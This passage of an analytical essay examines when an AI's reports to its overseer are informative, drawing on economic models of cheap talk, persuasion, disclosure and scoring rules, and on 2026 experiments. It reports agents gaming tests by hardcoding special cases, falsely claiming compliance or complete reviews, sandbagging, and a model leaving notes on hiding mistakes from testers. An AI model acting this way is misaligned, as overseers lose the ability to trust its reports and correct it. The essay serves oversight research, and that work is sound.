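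Each interval is thus longer than the one below it by 4*b*, which limits how many can fit between 0 and 1. *N* intervals fit only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the largest possible number as

$$N_{\max}=\left\lceil -\tfrac12+\tfrac12\sqrt{1+\tfrac{2}{b}}\,\right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For *b* = 1/20 the formula gives three intervals, which run from 0 to 0.13, from there to 0.47 and from there to 1. The overseer's expected loss is the sum of the cubed lengths divided by 12, or about 0.016. With no message she would choose 0.5 every time and lose 1/12, or about 0.083.

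| Bias *b* | Largest number of intervals | Overseer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 1/4 or more, only one interval is possible, so the AI conveys nothing. At smaller biases, the shortest interval is always at the bottom. An AI biased towards wide release can therefore be fairly precise when it recommends a small rollout, since this goes against its bias. When it recommends a large one, the overseer learns only that the right share lies in a long range.

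The table gives the best case. Lecture slides from Columbia University state that there is also an equilibrium for every smaller number of intervals, down to a single interval, where the overseer ignores everything the AI says. Crawford and Sobel showed, under some further assumptions, that the equilibrium with the most intervals is best for both sides, judged before the AI learns *ω*. If the two sides coordinate on it, the overseer does better the closer their aims are. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) identifies incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and gives a corrected proof, so the theorem still holds.

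Language models do not seem to communicate this way unprompted. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models the value of *ω*, the bias *b* and the payoff rule, and had each send one message to a receiver. The messages were mostly just *ω* + *b*. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. At a bias of 0.12, the messages scored 0.82 on a scale from 0 for no information to 1 for full disclosure, while the best equilibrium scores 0.18. These two results exclude one model that often ignored the required format. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. An overseer who knows the bias can subtract it from such a report and recover *ω* exactly. If she took the reports at face value at a bias of 0.12, she would lose about 0.014, less than half of what she would lose in the best equilibrium.

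People in laboratory versions of the game also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts. But the experiment may be weak evidence about models that have something to gain by being vague. Its receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's own messages, so it corrected for any constant exaggeration. A model that reported intervals would therefore have done worse than one that reported *ω* + *b*. When the prompt mentioned the equilibrium number of intervals, the four reasoning models named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, and the other four almost never did. So some models can produce the strategic answer, though they may have remembered the formula rather than derived it.

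### A reporting rule fixed in advance

In cheap talk, the AI chooses its message after it knows the facts. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who, before anyone knows the facts, commits to a disclosure rule that the receiver also knows. In the paper's example, a prosecutor chooses which investigation to run and must report the outcome honestly. The judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions, yet she convicts 60%.

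Suppose that the developer of the AI in the release example wants as many releases as possible and can set the AI's reporting rule. The developer has the AI report all sound work and 80% of faulty work as sound. The AI then reports 20% of faults, which is just enough to make the overseer indifferent between releasing and withholding the work reported as sound. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers, so the overseer releases it, and releases rise from 0 to 96% of all work. Over 1,000 pieces, she gains 8,000 on the sound ones and loses 8,000 on the 160 faulty ones, so her expected payoff stays at 0. If she would not release work when indifferent, the developer could have the AI report 21% of faults, which would give her an expected payoff of 0.1 per piece.

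A graph shows why the developer cannot do better. Plot the chance of release against the posterior probability of a fault, *p*. It is 1 up to *p* = 1/6 and 0 beyond. The only restriction on the posteriors is that they average 20%, so the developer can reach any height that a straight line between two points of the graph has at *p* = 0.2. The highest such line runs from the edge of the step at one sixth down to *p* = 1, and its height at 0.2 is

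$$\frac{1-0.2}{1-\tfrac16}=0.96$$

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender gains at least as much from a fixed rule as from any other form of communication. So no AI, however persuasive, can get more than 96% of its work released by an overseer who reasons correctly and knows how the AI's reports are produced. An overseer who releases more than that loses on average.

Whether an overseer benefits from a fixed reporting rule depends on what the developer who sets it wants. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) ranks Bayesian persuasion, in which the sender commits to a fixed rule, as the most trustworthy form of communication between people and AI systems, followed by verifiable disclosure and then cheap talk. Under the developer's rule, the overseer can rely on every admission of a fault, but she does no better than she would with cheap talk. In the rollout example,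 however, a fixed rule would help her a great deal. When she responds optimally, the AI's expected loss is always hers plus *b*², so a developer who shared the AI's aims would want her loss to be as small as possible and would choose a rule of exact reporting.

### The people who bear the faults

Under the developer's rule, 160 faulty pieces in 1,000 go out, compared with none before. The overseer's payoff hasn't changed, so she has no reason to object, but outsiders may be worse off. If they lose *L* on each faulty piece and gain *s* on each sound one, the report harms them whenever *L* is more than five times *s*.

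Suppose the law makes the overseer pay another 50 for each faulty release, so that she now loses 100. She then releases work only if the chance of a fault is at most one in eleven, and if the AI kept its old reporting rule, she would go back to holding everything. To get anything released, the developer must have the AI admit at least 60% of its faults. Releases fall from 96% to 88% of all work. Faulty releases fall from 160 to 80 per 1,000 pieces of work, because the liability forces the developer to make the report more informative. The overseer still earns 0 on average.

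### Whether training fixes the rule

A trained model arguably resembles a rule fixed in advance, because its developer sets its weights before it sees a particular piece of work. Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples of human institutions that come close to committing to a rule in this way, including a school's policy of giving only coarse grades and the requirement that researchers register clinical trials before enrolling patients. A developer that froze a model and published how often it admits known faults would be in a similar position.

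However, the overseer must know the rule, and she can't read it off the model's weights. Hasani Balyani and colleagues regard language models as cheap talkers because they answer after seeing the relevant facts and cannot commit to a policy that outsiders have verified.

Training can also gradually undermine the rule if the developer rewards the model for each release. When the model calls a faulty piece sound and the overseer releases it, training reinforces that answer, while admitting the fault earns no reward. The model therefore admits faults less and less often. Once the admission rate falls below 20%, an overseer who notices stops releasing.

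Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, analyse a simple learning algorithm that takes the AI's place in a version of Crawford and Sobel's model. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of what each message earns in each situation, favours the messages that have earned most, and occasionally tries a different one. The receiver can't tell when it is experimenting and interprets the message as usual, so the algorithm never learns how she would respond to a different rule for choosing messages. Calvano and colleagues conclude that such a learner "can only implement cheap talk".

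Calvano and colleagues' results are nevertheless fairly good for the receiver. When the algorithm and the receiver share aims, the algorithm learns to convey almost everything, even if its messages start out meaningless. When the algorithm is biased, its reporting never stabilizes. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, it grouped the highest states together and reported the lower ones almost exactly, but the meanings of its messages kept shifting as it exaggerated a little more each time. Both sides still did better on average than in the best equilibrium of the original model. This result depends on the receiver knowing the algorithm's current policy at every moment. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a receiver who lagged behind would learn less, and that communication might even break down completely. An overseer of a frequently updated language model is probably more like a receiver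 who lags behind.

Commitment can also be partial. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers a central bank that sometimes issues its official report and sometimes a message chosen by a political leader, and a firm that cannot tell which it has received. Similarly, if an AI follows its developer's rule half the time and always says "sound" the rest of the time, the rule must require it to admit 40% of faults for it to admit 20% overall. If the AI follows the rule less than a fifth of the time, the overseer holds everything, even if the rule is always to tell the truth.

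An overseer who can't observe an AI's reporting rule may still be able to count its admissions. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes work by Lin and Liu on senders who can secretly change what their messages mean as long as each message remains equally frequent. An AI that makes 40 admissions per 1,000 pieces could, for example, move them from faulty pieces to sound ones without changing the count. It would do this if it wanted faulty work in particular to be released, but an AI that gains equally from every release has no reason to, because the change would not get any more work released.

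### When the overseer does not know the AI's aims

In all of these models, the overseer knows how the AI's reports depend on the facts, so Good's theorem applies and the report can't leave her worse off on average. She infers that dependence from the AI's incentives, which she may not know for a real system. Asking the AI about its incentives doesn't solve this, because an AI that gains from being released also gains by claiming to be honest.

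She doesn't need to be certain of the AI's aims, though, as long as her probabilities are accurate. Suppose there is a probability *t* that the AI always reports truthfully, and that otherwise it calls everything sound to get its work released. It then admits faults at a rate of *t*, so she should release work it calls sound once *t* exceeds 20%. Now suppose that, if the AI isn't honest, it is a saboteur that calls faulty work sound and sound work faulty, to get the faulty work released and the sound work held. Releasing what the AI calls sound then earns her 8*t* − 10(1 − *t*), or 18*t* − 10, which is positive only if *t* is above about 56%. A probability of honesty that is high enough when a dishonest AI would merely want its work released may therefore be far too low when it would want to do harm.

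These averages also hide a risk, because one model may write all of the work. If the AI is equally likely to be honest or to want every piece released, the report is worth 3 per piece on average. But she has an even chance of gaining 8 or losing 2 per piece for as long as she relies on that model, or until enough faults surface for her to notice.

An overseer who can't put a probability on the AI's aims can still compare the best and worst cases. Fudenberg and Liang do this for a medical treatment that 40% of patients need. Treating a patient who needs it has a payoff of 1, and treating one who doesn't has a payoff of −1, so without further information the designer (their name for the human decision maker) treats nobody. The designer gives the AI a patient attribute that splits the population into groups of 40% and 60%, asks how it relates to the need for treatment, and acts on the answer.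 In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI says so, for an average payoff of 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the facts are the same, but the AI reports that two thirds of the larger group and nobody in the smaller group need treatment. The designer can't detect the lie because it matches the known total of 40%, and so treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, for an average payoff of −0.6.

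They propose limiting how many decisions the AI can influence. If only 25% of patients need treatment and the AI sees only an attribute that picks out 1% of them, it can cause at most that 1% to be treated wrongly. In the release example, an overseer who let the AI's report decide every one of 1,000 pieces would earn 8,000 on average from an honest AI and lose 10,000 to a saboteur. If she let it decide only ten pieces, chosen at random, and held the rest, she would earn 80 or lose 100. Trusting the AI is worthwhile at the same odds in both cases, but with ten pieces she loses much less if she is wrong about its aims.

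## Checks and rewards that make a report informative

An AI that gains from every release can call all its work sound because it loses nothing by making the claim and the overseer cannot check it. Either condition can change. The overseer can ask for evidence the AI cannot fake, or compare its report with a check of her own. The AI's developer can also reward it for accurate reports, so that it loses something by making a false one.

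### Evidence that the AI can withhold but not forge

Suppose the AI tests each piece of work and an outside program records the results in a log. The AI can include the log in its report or leave it out, but can't alter it. Economists call this verifiable disclosure. Depending on the log, the probability of a fault is 2%, 10%, 16%, 22% or 50%. These five values are equally common, so the average is still 20%. Assume for now that the overseer releases an update to more users when she thinks a fault is less likely, and that the AI gains from each extra user.

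If the AI left out every log, she would learn nothing from a missing log and would stay at 20%. But an AI with a log of 2%, 10% or 16% would do better by showing it. Once it shows those, a missing log means 22% or 50%, which average 36%, so an AI with a 22% log does better by showing that too. That leaves only the 50% log, which she can infer when no log is shown. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published this unravelling argument in separate papers in 1981. The AI shows its logs without being ordered to, because she draws the worst conclusion when one is missing.

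If the overseer can only release or hold the work, the AI has no reason to show her the 22% log. She still releases the work with the three best logs and holds the rest, so her average payoff is 2.6 per piece, the same as if she had read every log herself.

The argument depends on her knowing that a log exists. Suppose the tests crash on half of the pieces, and she can't tell those pieces from ones whose log the AI has left out. In the version with gradual releases, the AI now leaves out the logs that show a 50% chance of a fault, and a piece with no log has a 25% chance of a fault on average. She therefore releases the worst work too widely and the untested work not widely enough. Her estimates are still right on average because she knows how often the tests crash.

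An overseer who doesn't know that the reporter had more to disclose can be wrong on average. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) describes a buyer who is forecasting an event with a probability of 10%. The seller knows two facts. The first alone would raise the probability to 40%, but the two together would raise it only to 20%. A seller rewarded for how much the information seems to improve the forecast earns more by revealing only the first fact. A buyer who knew that the seller had a second fact could work out what it was, because if it had pointed the other way, it would have raised the probability to 50% and the seller would have revealed it.

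The same thing can happen in the release example. The AI shows the overseer a passed test, which on its own would lower the probability of a fault to 10%, and leaves out a failed one that would raise it to 25%. She releases the work and expects to earn 4, but pieces with this pair of results lose 5 on average. Everything the AI told her was true, but she was wrong about how it chose what to show her, so Good's second assumption fails.

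Salespeople do this too. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has a lower projected lifetime cost. The buyer may not know which other charts the salesman could have brought. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) finds that the effects of selective disclosure depend partly on whether recipients are wary. An overseer can more easily be wary by listing in advance the tests the AI must run and counting any missing result as a failure.

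### Comparing the report with a noisy check

Often the overseer has no log, only a rough check of her own, such as a monitor. Silva asks whether a report from an AI that always wants its work released becomes useful once the overseer has a signal correlated with what the AI knows. The AI must report before it learns what the signal shows.

In the release example, adding the AI's report to the monitor does not help the overseer. The selective monitor, which flags 80% of faulty work and 10% of sound work, is worth 5.2 per piece to her. She could try to get more by letting the AI's report determine which rule she uses to release work based on the monitor's result. An AI with sound work would send the report that leads to the rule most favourable to sound work, and an AI with faulty work could send the same report. Silva proves that the overseer loses nothing by letting it do so. She then in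 effect applies one rule to all work, which she could have done without a report, so she still earns 5.2.

The result extends to many kinds of good and bad work if her signal is "ordered", meaning that she can rank its possible values so that a higher value always favours every good kind over every bad kind. In Silva's example, a firm decides whether to promote a worker and sees only his sales record. All able workers stand out in the same way, by selling more, so a self-appraisal adds nothing to the record.

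Self-appraisals do help when good workers have different strengths. A firm can let each worker choose between an evaluation of his technical skills and one of his social skills, and specialists will choose the one that tests their strength. Weak workers get the same choice, but it doesn't help them because they are strong in neither.

An overseer might have two automated checkers, A and B. Only one of them can follow any given piece of sound work, A for half of the pieces and B for the other half, and only the AI knows which. A checker always passes sound work that it can follow, and it passes half of all other work, sound or faulty, at random. Without a report, the overseer does best to release the pieces that both checkers pass. Out of 1,000 pieces, she then releases 400 sound and 50 faulty ones, for a payoff of 1.5 per piece. If she instead asks the AI to name a checker and goes by that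 checker's result, she releases all 800 sound pieces and 100 faulty ones. Her payoff doubles to 3 per piece, even though the AI wants every piece released.

This works only if the AI doesn't know the checkers' results when it reports. An AI that could run both checkers first would name one that had passed the work. Three quarters of faulty pieces pass at least one checker, so an overseer who kept following the report would release 150 faulty pieces and earn 0.5, less than she would earn by ignoring it. Coding agents can often run the same tests as their overseers, so an overseer may need to keep some of her tests private.

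A noisy check can also discourage exaggeration. In another of Silva's examples, a buyer's test usually shows a product's true quality but sometimes shows a different value at random. In some cases the buyer does best to buy only if the result matches the quality the seller announced. A seller with a fairly good product then announces its true quality, because a higher claim would probably not match the result.

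In Silva's setting, the overseer can't be worse off for having her own check, because without it the AI would tell her nothing useful. That may not hold when their aims partly coincide and the AI was already telling her something useful. Silva cites three papers in which the sender (here, the AI) communicates less when the receiver (the overseer) has her own signal, and one in which the sender communicates more.

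### Rewarding accuracy

The overseer can also ask the AI for a probability instead of a verdict, and reward it according to how close that probability comes to what happens. A scoring rule is a formula for this reward. It is proper if the AI can't raise its expected score by stating a probability other than the one it believes, and strictly proper if doing so always lowers its expected score.

The best-known example is the quadratic or Brier rule. Let *x* be 1 if the work turns out sound and 0 if it turns out faulty, and let *r* be the reported probability that it is sound. The AI's penalty is (*r* − *x*)². If it believes that the probability is *p*, its expected penalty is

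$$p(1-r)^2+(1-p)r^2=(r-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the AI minimizes its expected penalty by reporting *r* = *p*, which makes the first term zero. For example, an AI that believes its work is 70% likely to be sound expects a penalty of 0.21 if it reports 70%. If it reports 90%, it expects 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the exaggeration, 0.2.

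Some reasonable-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the distance between *r* and *x*, the same AI would expect a penalty of 0.3 for reporting 100% and 0.42 for reporting 70%, so it would always claim to be certain.

Rewarding calibration is also different from rewarding honesty. A forecaster is calibrated if, for instance, 80% of the pieces it calls 80% likely to be sound are sound. An AI that reports 80% for every piece in the release example is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help distinguish sound pieces from unsound ones. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* finds that existing ways of scoring calibration over a series of forecasts are all far from truthful, meaning that a forecaster can lower its expected penalty by misstating its beliefs.

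A proper score also can't make an AI reveal how sure it is of the probability it reports. The blog post *Calibration resolves epistemic uncertainty* (2024) describes results by Viktor Bengs and colleagues, who show that no loss function gives a learning system an incentive to faithfully represent its uncertainty about its own probabilities.

### When the report also decides the release

Under a proper score, an AI does best by reporting honestly only if it gains nothing else from its report. When an overseer uses the report to decide on a release, the AI can also gain approval. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, a preprint by Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), studies an AI that values approval and is subject to the quadratic penalty or another strictly proper one.

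In their main example, the overseer wants to approve any action that is at least 40% likely to succeed, and approval is worth 0.09 to the AI in the same units as the penalty. If she approves whenever the AI reports 40% or more, an AI that puts the chance of success at 30% loses 0.01 by reporting 40% and gains 0.09. Any AI that puts the chance above 10% will therefore report at least 40% and get its action approved.

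She might weaken the incentive by making the chance of approval rise in a straight line with the report. Under the quadratic rule, every AI would then exaggerate by the same amount (except near the ends of the scale), and she could subtract it. But she wants to approve everything above 40% and nothing below, which a straight line can't do. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that her best rule is never a straight line, provided that approval isn't so valuable that an AI at the 40% mark would gain even by reporting 100%. Any other rule makes truthful reporting suboptimal for some AIs, so her own attempt to decide as well as possible causes the misreporting. Lovén and Tarkoma credit Craig Boutilier's earlier work for the underlying conflict between scores and decisions.

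The proposed remedy is to raise the threshold for approval. An AI that believes 40% loses (0.7 − 0.4)² = 0.09 by reporting 70%. If the overseer approves only reports of 70% or more, an AI that believes less than 40% would lose more by reporting 70% than approval is worth to it.

| AI's belief that the action will succeed | Its report | Overseer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | Its true belief | Withhold approval |
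| 40% to 70% | 70% | Approve |
| Above 70% | Its true belief | Approve |

The overseer now makes the same decisions she would make if she could read the AI's beliefs, however common each belief is. But the reports in the middle row are still inflated, and they will mislead anyone else who relies on the number, such as a clinician who reads an AI's triage score without knowing about the bar. Lovén and Tarkoma called sharp thresholds "the calibration-preserving design" in an early abstract, but dropped the claim in the revised paper.

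The cut-off can be gradual. In the example, the chance of approval can rise steadily from zero at a report of 55% to certainty at 70%. A gentler slope leads to some wrong decisions, but the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall in slope, so it is very small when the slope is only slightly too gentle.

In the release example, the overseer wants to release work that is at least five sixths, or 83.3%, likely to be sound. If a release is worth 0.01 to the AI, she should release only work that the AI reports as at least 93.3% likely to be sound. If a release is worth more than 1/36, or about 0.028, no cutoff works, because an AI whose work falls just short of five sixths would gain even by reporting 100% to get it released. Lovén and Tarkoma show that she can still screen correctly by releasing only a random share of the work reported at 100%. If a release is worth 1/9, that share is a quarter,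 so she holds back three quarters of the work she would like to release.

To set the bar, she must know how much the AI values a release relative to accuracy. If she thinks this ratio is 0.01 when it is 0.04, the AI will report 93.3% for any work that is between 73.3% and 93.3% likely to be sound. She loses 6 on average by releasing a piece at the bottom of that range. Lovén and Tarkoma acknowledge that the ratio comes from the AI's training, which the overseer may not control, and that they model a single decision about a single number. Their model also scores every report, including reports on work that she holds. In practice, someone would have to find out whether the held work was sound, or else the accuracy reward would depend on her decision too.

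Their overseer announces her bar and keeps to it. If she can't commit to a bar, a weak penalty may make her trust the report less. In *Costly miscalibration*, Guo and Shmaya (2021) study a forecasting platform that is penalized for miscalibration, and find that its customer responds less to the forecasts when the penalty is weak.

A developer can reduce the AI's exaggeration by giving accuracy more weight in training. It could eliminate the exaggeration by subtracting from the AI's reward exactly what the AI gains each time the overseer approves, but Lovén and Tarkoma point out that this isn't possible for an AI whose rewards are already fixed. Making the AI's reward for approval independent of its report would also restore honesty. Confession training does something similar by rewarding honesty separately from the task, but the conflict of interest returns if the AI gains from decisions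 that people base on its confessions.

### Claims and denials of ability

Scoring a report requires an outcome to compare it with. When an AI reports on its own abilities, the obvious outcome is its performance on a test, but the AI can choose to perform badly. Mahran argues in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, an October 2026 preprint, that testing can therefore refute an AI's false claim to have an ability but not its false claim to lack one.

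The argument is about which inputs a system can tell apart. In one of Mahran's examples, a system misreads an 8 as a 3. If it is shown two solutions to a problem that are identical except that one ends in 3 and the other in 8, it must respond to both in the same way. If it claims to see the difference, an evaluator can ask it to repeat the final digit of each, and it will get one wrong. But a system that reads both digits correctly can pretend to confuse them by treating every 8 as a 3. Its replies will then be identical to those of the system that really misreads, so no test based only on replies can expose it.

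Mahran concludes that a self-report made for strategic reasons adds nothing to testing. An evaluator still has to test any ability the model claims to have, and no test can confirm that the model lacks an ability it denies having. So anyone who argues from tests alone that a model lacks a dangerous ability must assume that the model cooperated with the tests.

The proof assumes that the system always gives the same reply to the same input and remembers nothing between tests. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so one that can't tell 3 from 8 might guess right both times. Mahran shows that the chance of this is at most a quarter, and that testing each input five times cuts it to less than one in 1,000. The theory doesn't cover agents that keep notes from one test to the next.

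A bigger problem for the first half of the argument is that language models can usually copy out their input. By Mahran's definition, a system that can do this tells all its inputs apart, even if it doesn't understand them. Most of its mistakes are then failures of competence, but the theory covers only the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for competence but doesn't guarantee it. If an AI claims it can fix a certain kind of bug and then tries and fails, it has still refuted its claim, but ordinary testing can show this without the theorem.

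The second half, about denials, seems sounder. But it shows only that a perfect imitation of a weaker system exists, and the AI may not know how the weaker system behaves or be able to reproduce it. Even a poor imitation wouldn't prove concealment, because an honest system with unusual weaknesses could make the same mistakes.

The result also applies only to a fixed model that the evaluator observes through its replies, but a developer can change the model. Mahran discusses experiments in which Cameron Tice and colleagues added random noise to the weights of models that had been told to underperform. Scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker one unless given a password. Further training on a few good demonstrations often restored the hidden ability.

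Strategic self-reports can help an overseer when tests are noisy or require substantial resources, so the conclusion that they add nothing is too strong in those cases. The AI that named a checker reported strategically, and its report doubled the overseer's payoff. Even when tests are exact, a report can show her where to look. If the AI names the one faulty function among 1,000, she can confirm it with a single test. Mahran's proofs often assume that the evaluator tries every input, but Mahran acknowledges that this is infeasible and leaves open how many resources the search would require.

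A denial can also be good evidence even if no test could refute it. An AI that gains from releases usually loses one by saying it couldn't verify its work, so it has little reason to say so falsely. An AI that gains by seeming weak, perhaps because its developer would restrict a more capable model, has the opposite incentive, so its denials are much weaker evidence. For such an AI, Mahran recommends adding a source of information that the AI can't influence, such as a log it can't write to. If the evaluator checks all the sources against each other, an AI that controls one of them can hide only what the others miss.

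## What experiments show about models' reports on themselves

In the release example, a self-report has no value until *h*, the share of faults that the AI admits, exceeds 20%. Two things limit *h*. The AI has to detect a fault before it can report it, and its training must have left it willing to say so. If *d* is the share of faults it detects and *a* is the share of detected faults it admits, then

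$$h = d \times a$$

An AI that detects 60% of its faults (*d*) and admits half of those has an *h* of 30%. If it never calls sound work faulty, its report is worth 1 per piece, and would be worth 4 if it admitted every fault it detected. Because *h* can't exceed *d*, an AI that detects fewer than 20% of its faults can't give a useful report, even if it admits every fault it detects.

An experiment that only counts admissions measures the product of *a* and *d*. To measure *a* alone, researchers ask about something that is clearly in the model's context, such as code it has just written. To measure *d*, they change something inside the model that its text doesn't reveal, and give it no reason to hide what it detects. Most experiments on 2026 models measure *a*.

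### What agents admit when asked

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the task description or each other, so a model could pass only by cheating. The models cheated 55 times, always by writing a special case into the code to satisfy a faulty test. Ghosh then asked for a final report on what the model had changed, why, and anything the user should know, and all 55 reports mentioned the special case. Before that question, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 hadn't mentioned it any of the 52 times they cheated. They had mostly written no visible text, so they had omitted the cheat rather than denied it.

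Other agents make false statements in their reports. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined the final reports that agents wrote after breaking a rule. Gemma 4 26B falsely claimed to have complied in 12 of 20 cases and Muse Glimmer 30B in 12 of 19, while Qwen 3.8 27B (10 cases) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (5 cases) never did. The six models that broke rules most often each disclosed the violation in at most 9 of their 19 or 20 cases, whereas the other six each disclosed it in most of theirs. An overseer who assumed that every model admits violations at the average rate would put too much trust in the models that break rules most often.

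These agents could have lost track of what they did. *The Agent Knew* (2026) tested this on four open-weight models by inserting the true activity log just before the agent wrote its report. Among agents that had broken a rule and then asked for permission, the log reduced the rate of false reports only from 80% to 71%, so missing information was not the main cause. Such a retroactive request was a warning sign of a false report. Across 1,081 violations by agents that had read the decisive fact, 70% of reports were false when the agent had made a retroactive request and 8% when it had not.

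Some agents' written reasoning also shows that they recognised what they were doing. In 34% of the 467 cheating episodes in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), the agent called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating, and in 35% it considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*, GPT-5.6 Sol repeatedly left instructions during training telling later iterations how to hide mistakes from testers.

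But a model can have all the facts and still not treat a false statement as a lie. In the *Trilemma* (2026) experiments, an ordinary task and norm were enough to produce false statements, and the agents' reasoning rarely treated them as deception. If an overseer asked such an agent whether it had deceived anyone, the agent might sincerely say no.

Agents also misreport unfinished work, which is a milder and apparently more common problem. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. The runs that overclaimed were also more likely to miss planted defects than runs that touched every file.

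Overseers should probably ask about a particular piece of work, not about a model's habits. *AgentHabit* (2026) asked 14 models how they typically respond to their own mistakes, and in 96.4% of answers they said they explicitly admit them. In actual tasks, they did so in 22.9% of cases. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a model that admitted 40% of its mistakes could truthfully say every time that it typically admits them, if that was its most common response. However, admission was the most common observed response for only one of the 14 models.

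### From test results to a posterior

Ghosh also had a language model read only the final reports and flag the cheats. It flagged all 55 cheats and 5 of the 202 honest passes. If the same rates held in the release example, it would flag all 200 faulty pieces in 1,000 and about 20 of the 800 sound ones. The posterior probability of a fault would be 200/220, or 91%, after a flag and zero otherwise. The overseer would release the 780 unflagged pieces and earn 7.8 per piece, almost as much as with perfect information.

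All 46 cheats in one subset were disclosed, but the sample is small, and Ghosh gives a 95% confidence interval for the disclosure rate that extends down to 92.3%. At that rate, 15 faulty pieces in 1,000 would go unflagged and the overseer would earn 7.0 per piece.

It matters more whether faults in deployment resemble the cheats in the test. On the benchmark, a model can only fail or cheat, and its cheats are deliberate, short and visible in the conversation. Faults in deployment also include bugs that the model never noticed. If only a quarter of the faults in the release example are shortcuts the model knows about, *h* is only 25% even when the model admits every one of them, and the value of its report falls to 0.3 per piece.

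| Self-report | Faults admitted | Chance of a fault if nothing is flagged | Value per piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not asked for (Sonnet and Opus) | 0% | 20% | 0 |
| Asked for, rates as in the test | 100% | 0% | 7.8 |
| Asked for, lower end of the interval | 92.3% | 1.9% | 7.0 |
| Asked for, three quarters of faults unnoticed | 25% | 16.1% | 0.3 |

Faults may also be less common in deployment than in tests designed to induce misconduct. If only 1% of deployed work were faulty, the same flag would raise the probability of a fault to 29%, not 91%. The flag would still be useful, because 29% is above the one-sixth threshold. But most flagged pieces would be sound, and an overseer who remembered the 91% would be far too sure of each flag.

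A third difference is what the model gains by its answer. Ghosh asked for the report after the task was finished, when nothing further depended on it. In the release example, an admission stops the release, so a model that has learned to get its work released would have a reason not to admit anything. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Only one of 570 baseline transcripts contains a remark that the task looked like a test, but the transcripts omit the models' hidden thinking, so the count is weak evidence of what the models recognised.

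### Confessions

OpenAI tried to raise *a* through confession training, which rewards honesty separately from performance on the task. A model that cheated in its answer keeps the reward for that answer even if it confesses. The method aims to remove the strategic motive, so Mahran's claim that strategic self-reports add nothing to testing is not an objection to it.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of its 2025 models, to write a confession whenever it receives a system message asking for one. The model first lists the explicit and implicit instructions and objectives that its answer should have satisfied. It then analyses whether the answer satisfied each one, and lists any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession on how complete the list of objectives is, how accurate the analysis is and how well it covers the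 uncertainties. The reward model has no information about whether the answer actually complied, since a developer who had that information could simply penalise the violation.

OpenAI evaluated the model on datasets that differed from the training data and were designed to provoke misconduct, including scheming, hacking, breaking instructions and hallucination. Averaged across these datasets, the probability that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4%. OpenAI calls these cases false negatives, but 4.4% is a share of all cases, not just violations, so it doesn't mean that the model confessed to 95.6% of its violations. The model would have left 8.8% of its violations unconfessed if it had misbehaved in half of all cases, and 44% if it had misbehaved in a tenth of them. OpenAI says the model was very likely to confess when it had misbehaved, so 8.8% is presumably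 nearer the truth.

Almost all of the missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise that it had made a mistake. A reward for honesty can't fix these failures of detection. The model also made some false confessions, and OpenAI attributes most errors of both kinds to honest confusion. Confessions stayed effective even when the model answered without first writing out a chain of thought. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept that used relatively little computation and data.

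*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's confessions before and after a newer version of the confession training. When the model had not misbehaved, training changed little, because the untrained model already mostly said that it had behaved well or did not raise the matter. When it had misbehaved, the biggest change was that it more often said plainly that it had failed an objective, instead of saying it was unsure. Training therefore seems to have made the confessions more thorough rather than made a lying model honest. The evaluations induced misconduct, but they may have put little pressure on the model to lie about it afterwards.

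Results seemed to get worse on one evaluation for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The model had read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent misses, it admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it was trying to stay under the limit. An overseer who needed to know the model's aim would have missed it.

### Self-report fine-tuning

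OpenAI's evaluations mostly tested whether a model admits to misconduct when it has no obvious reason to hide it. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tested a model instructed to keep a secret. They first fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations built from 385 school-level questions. The model gives a correct answer in half of the conversations and a false one in the rest. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model always replies honestly.

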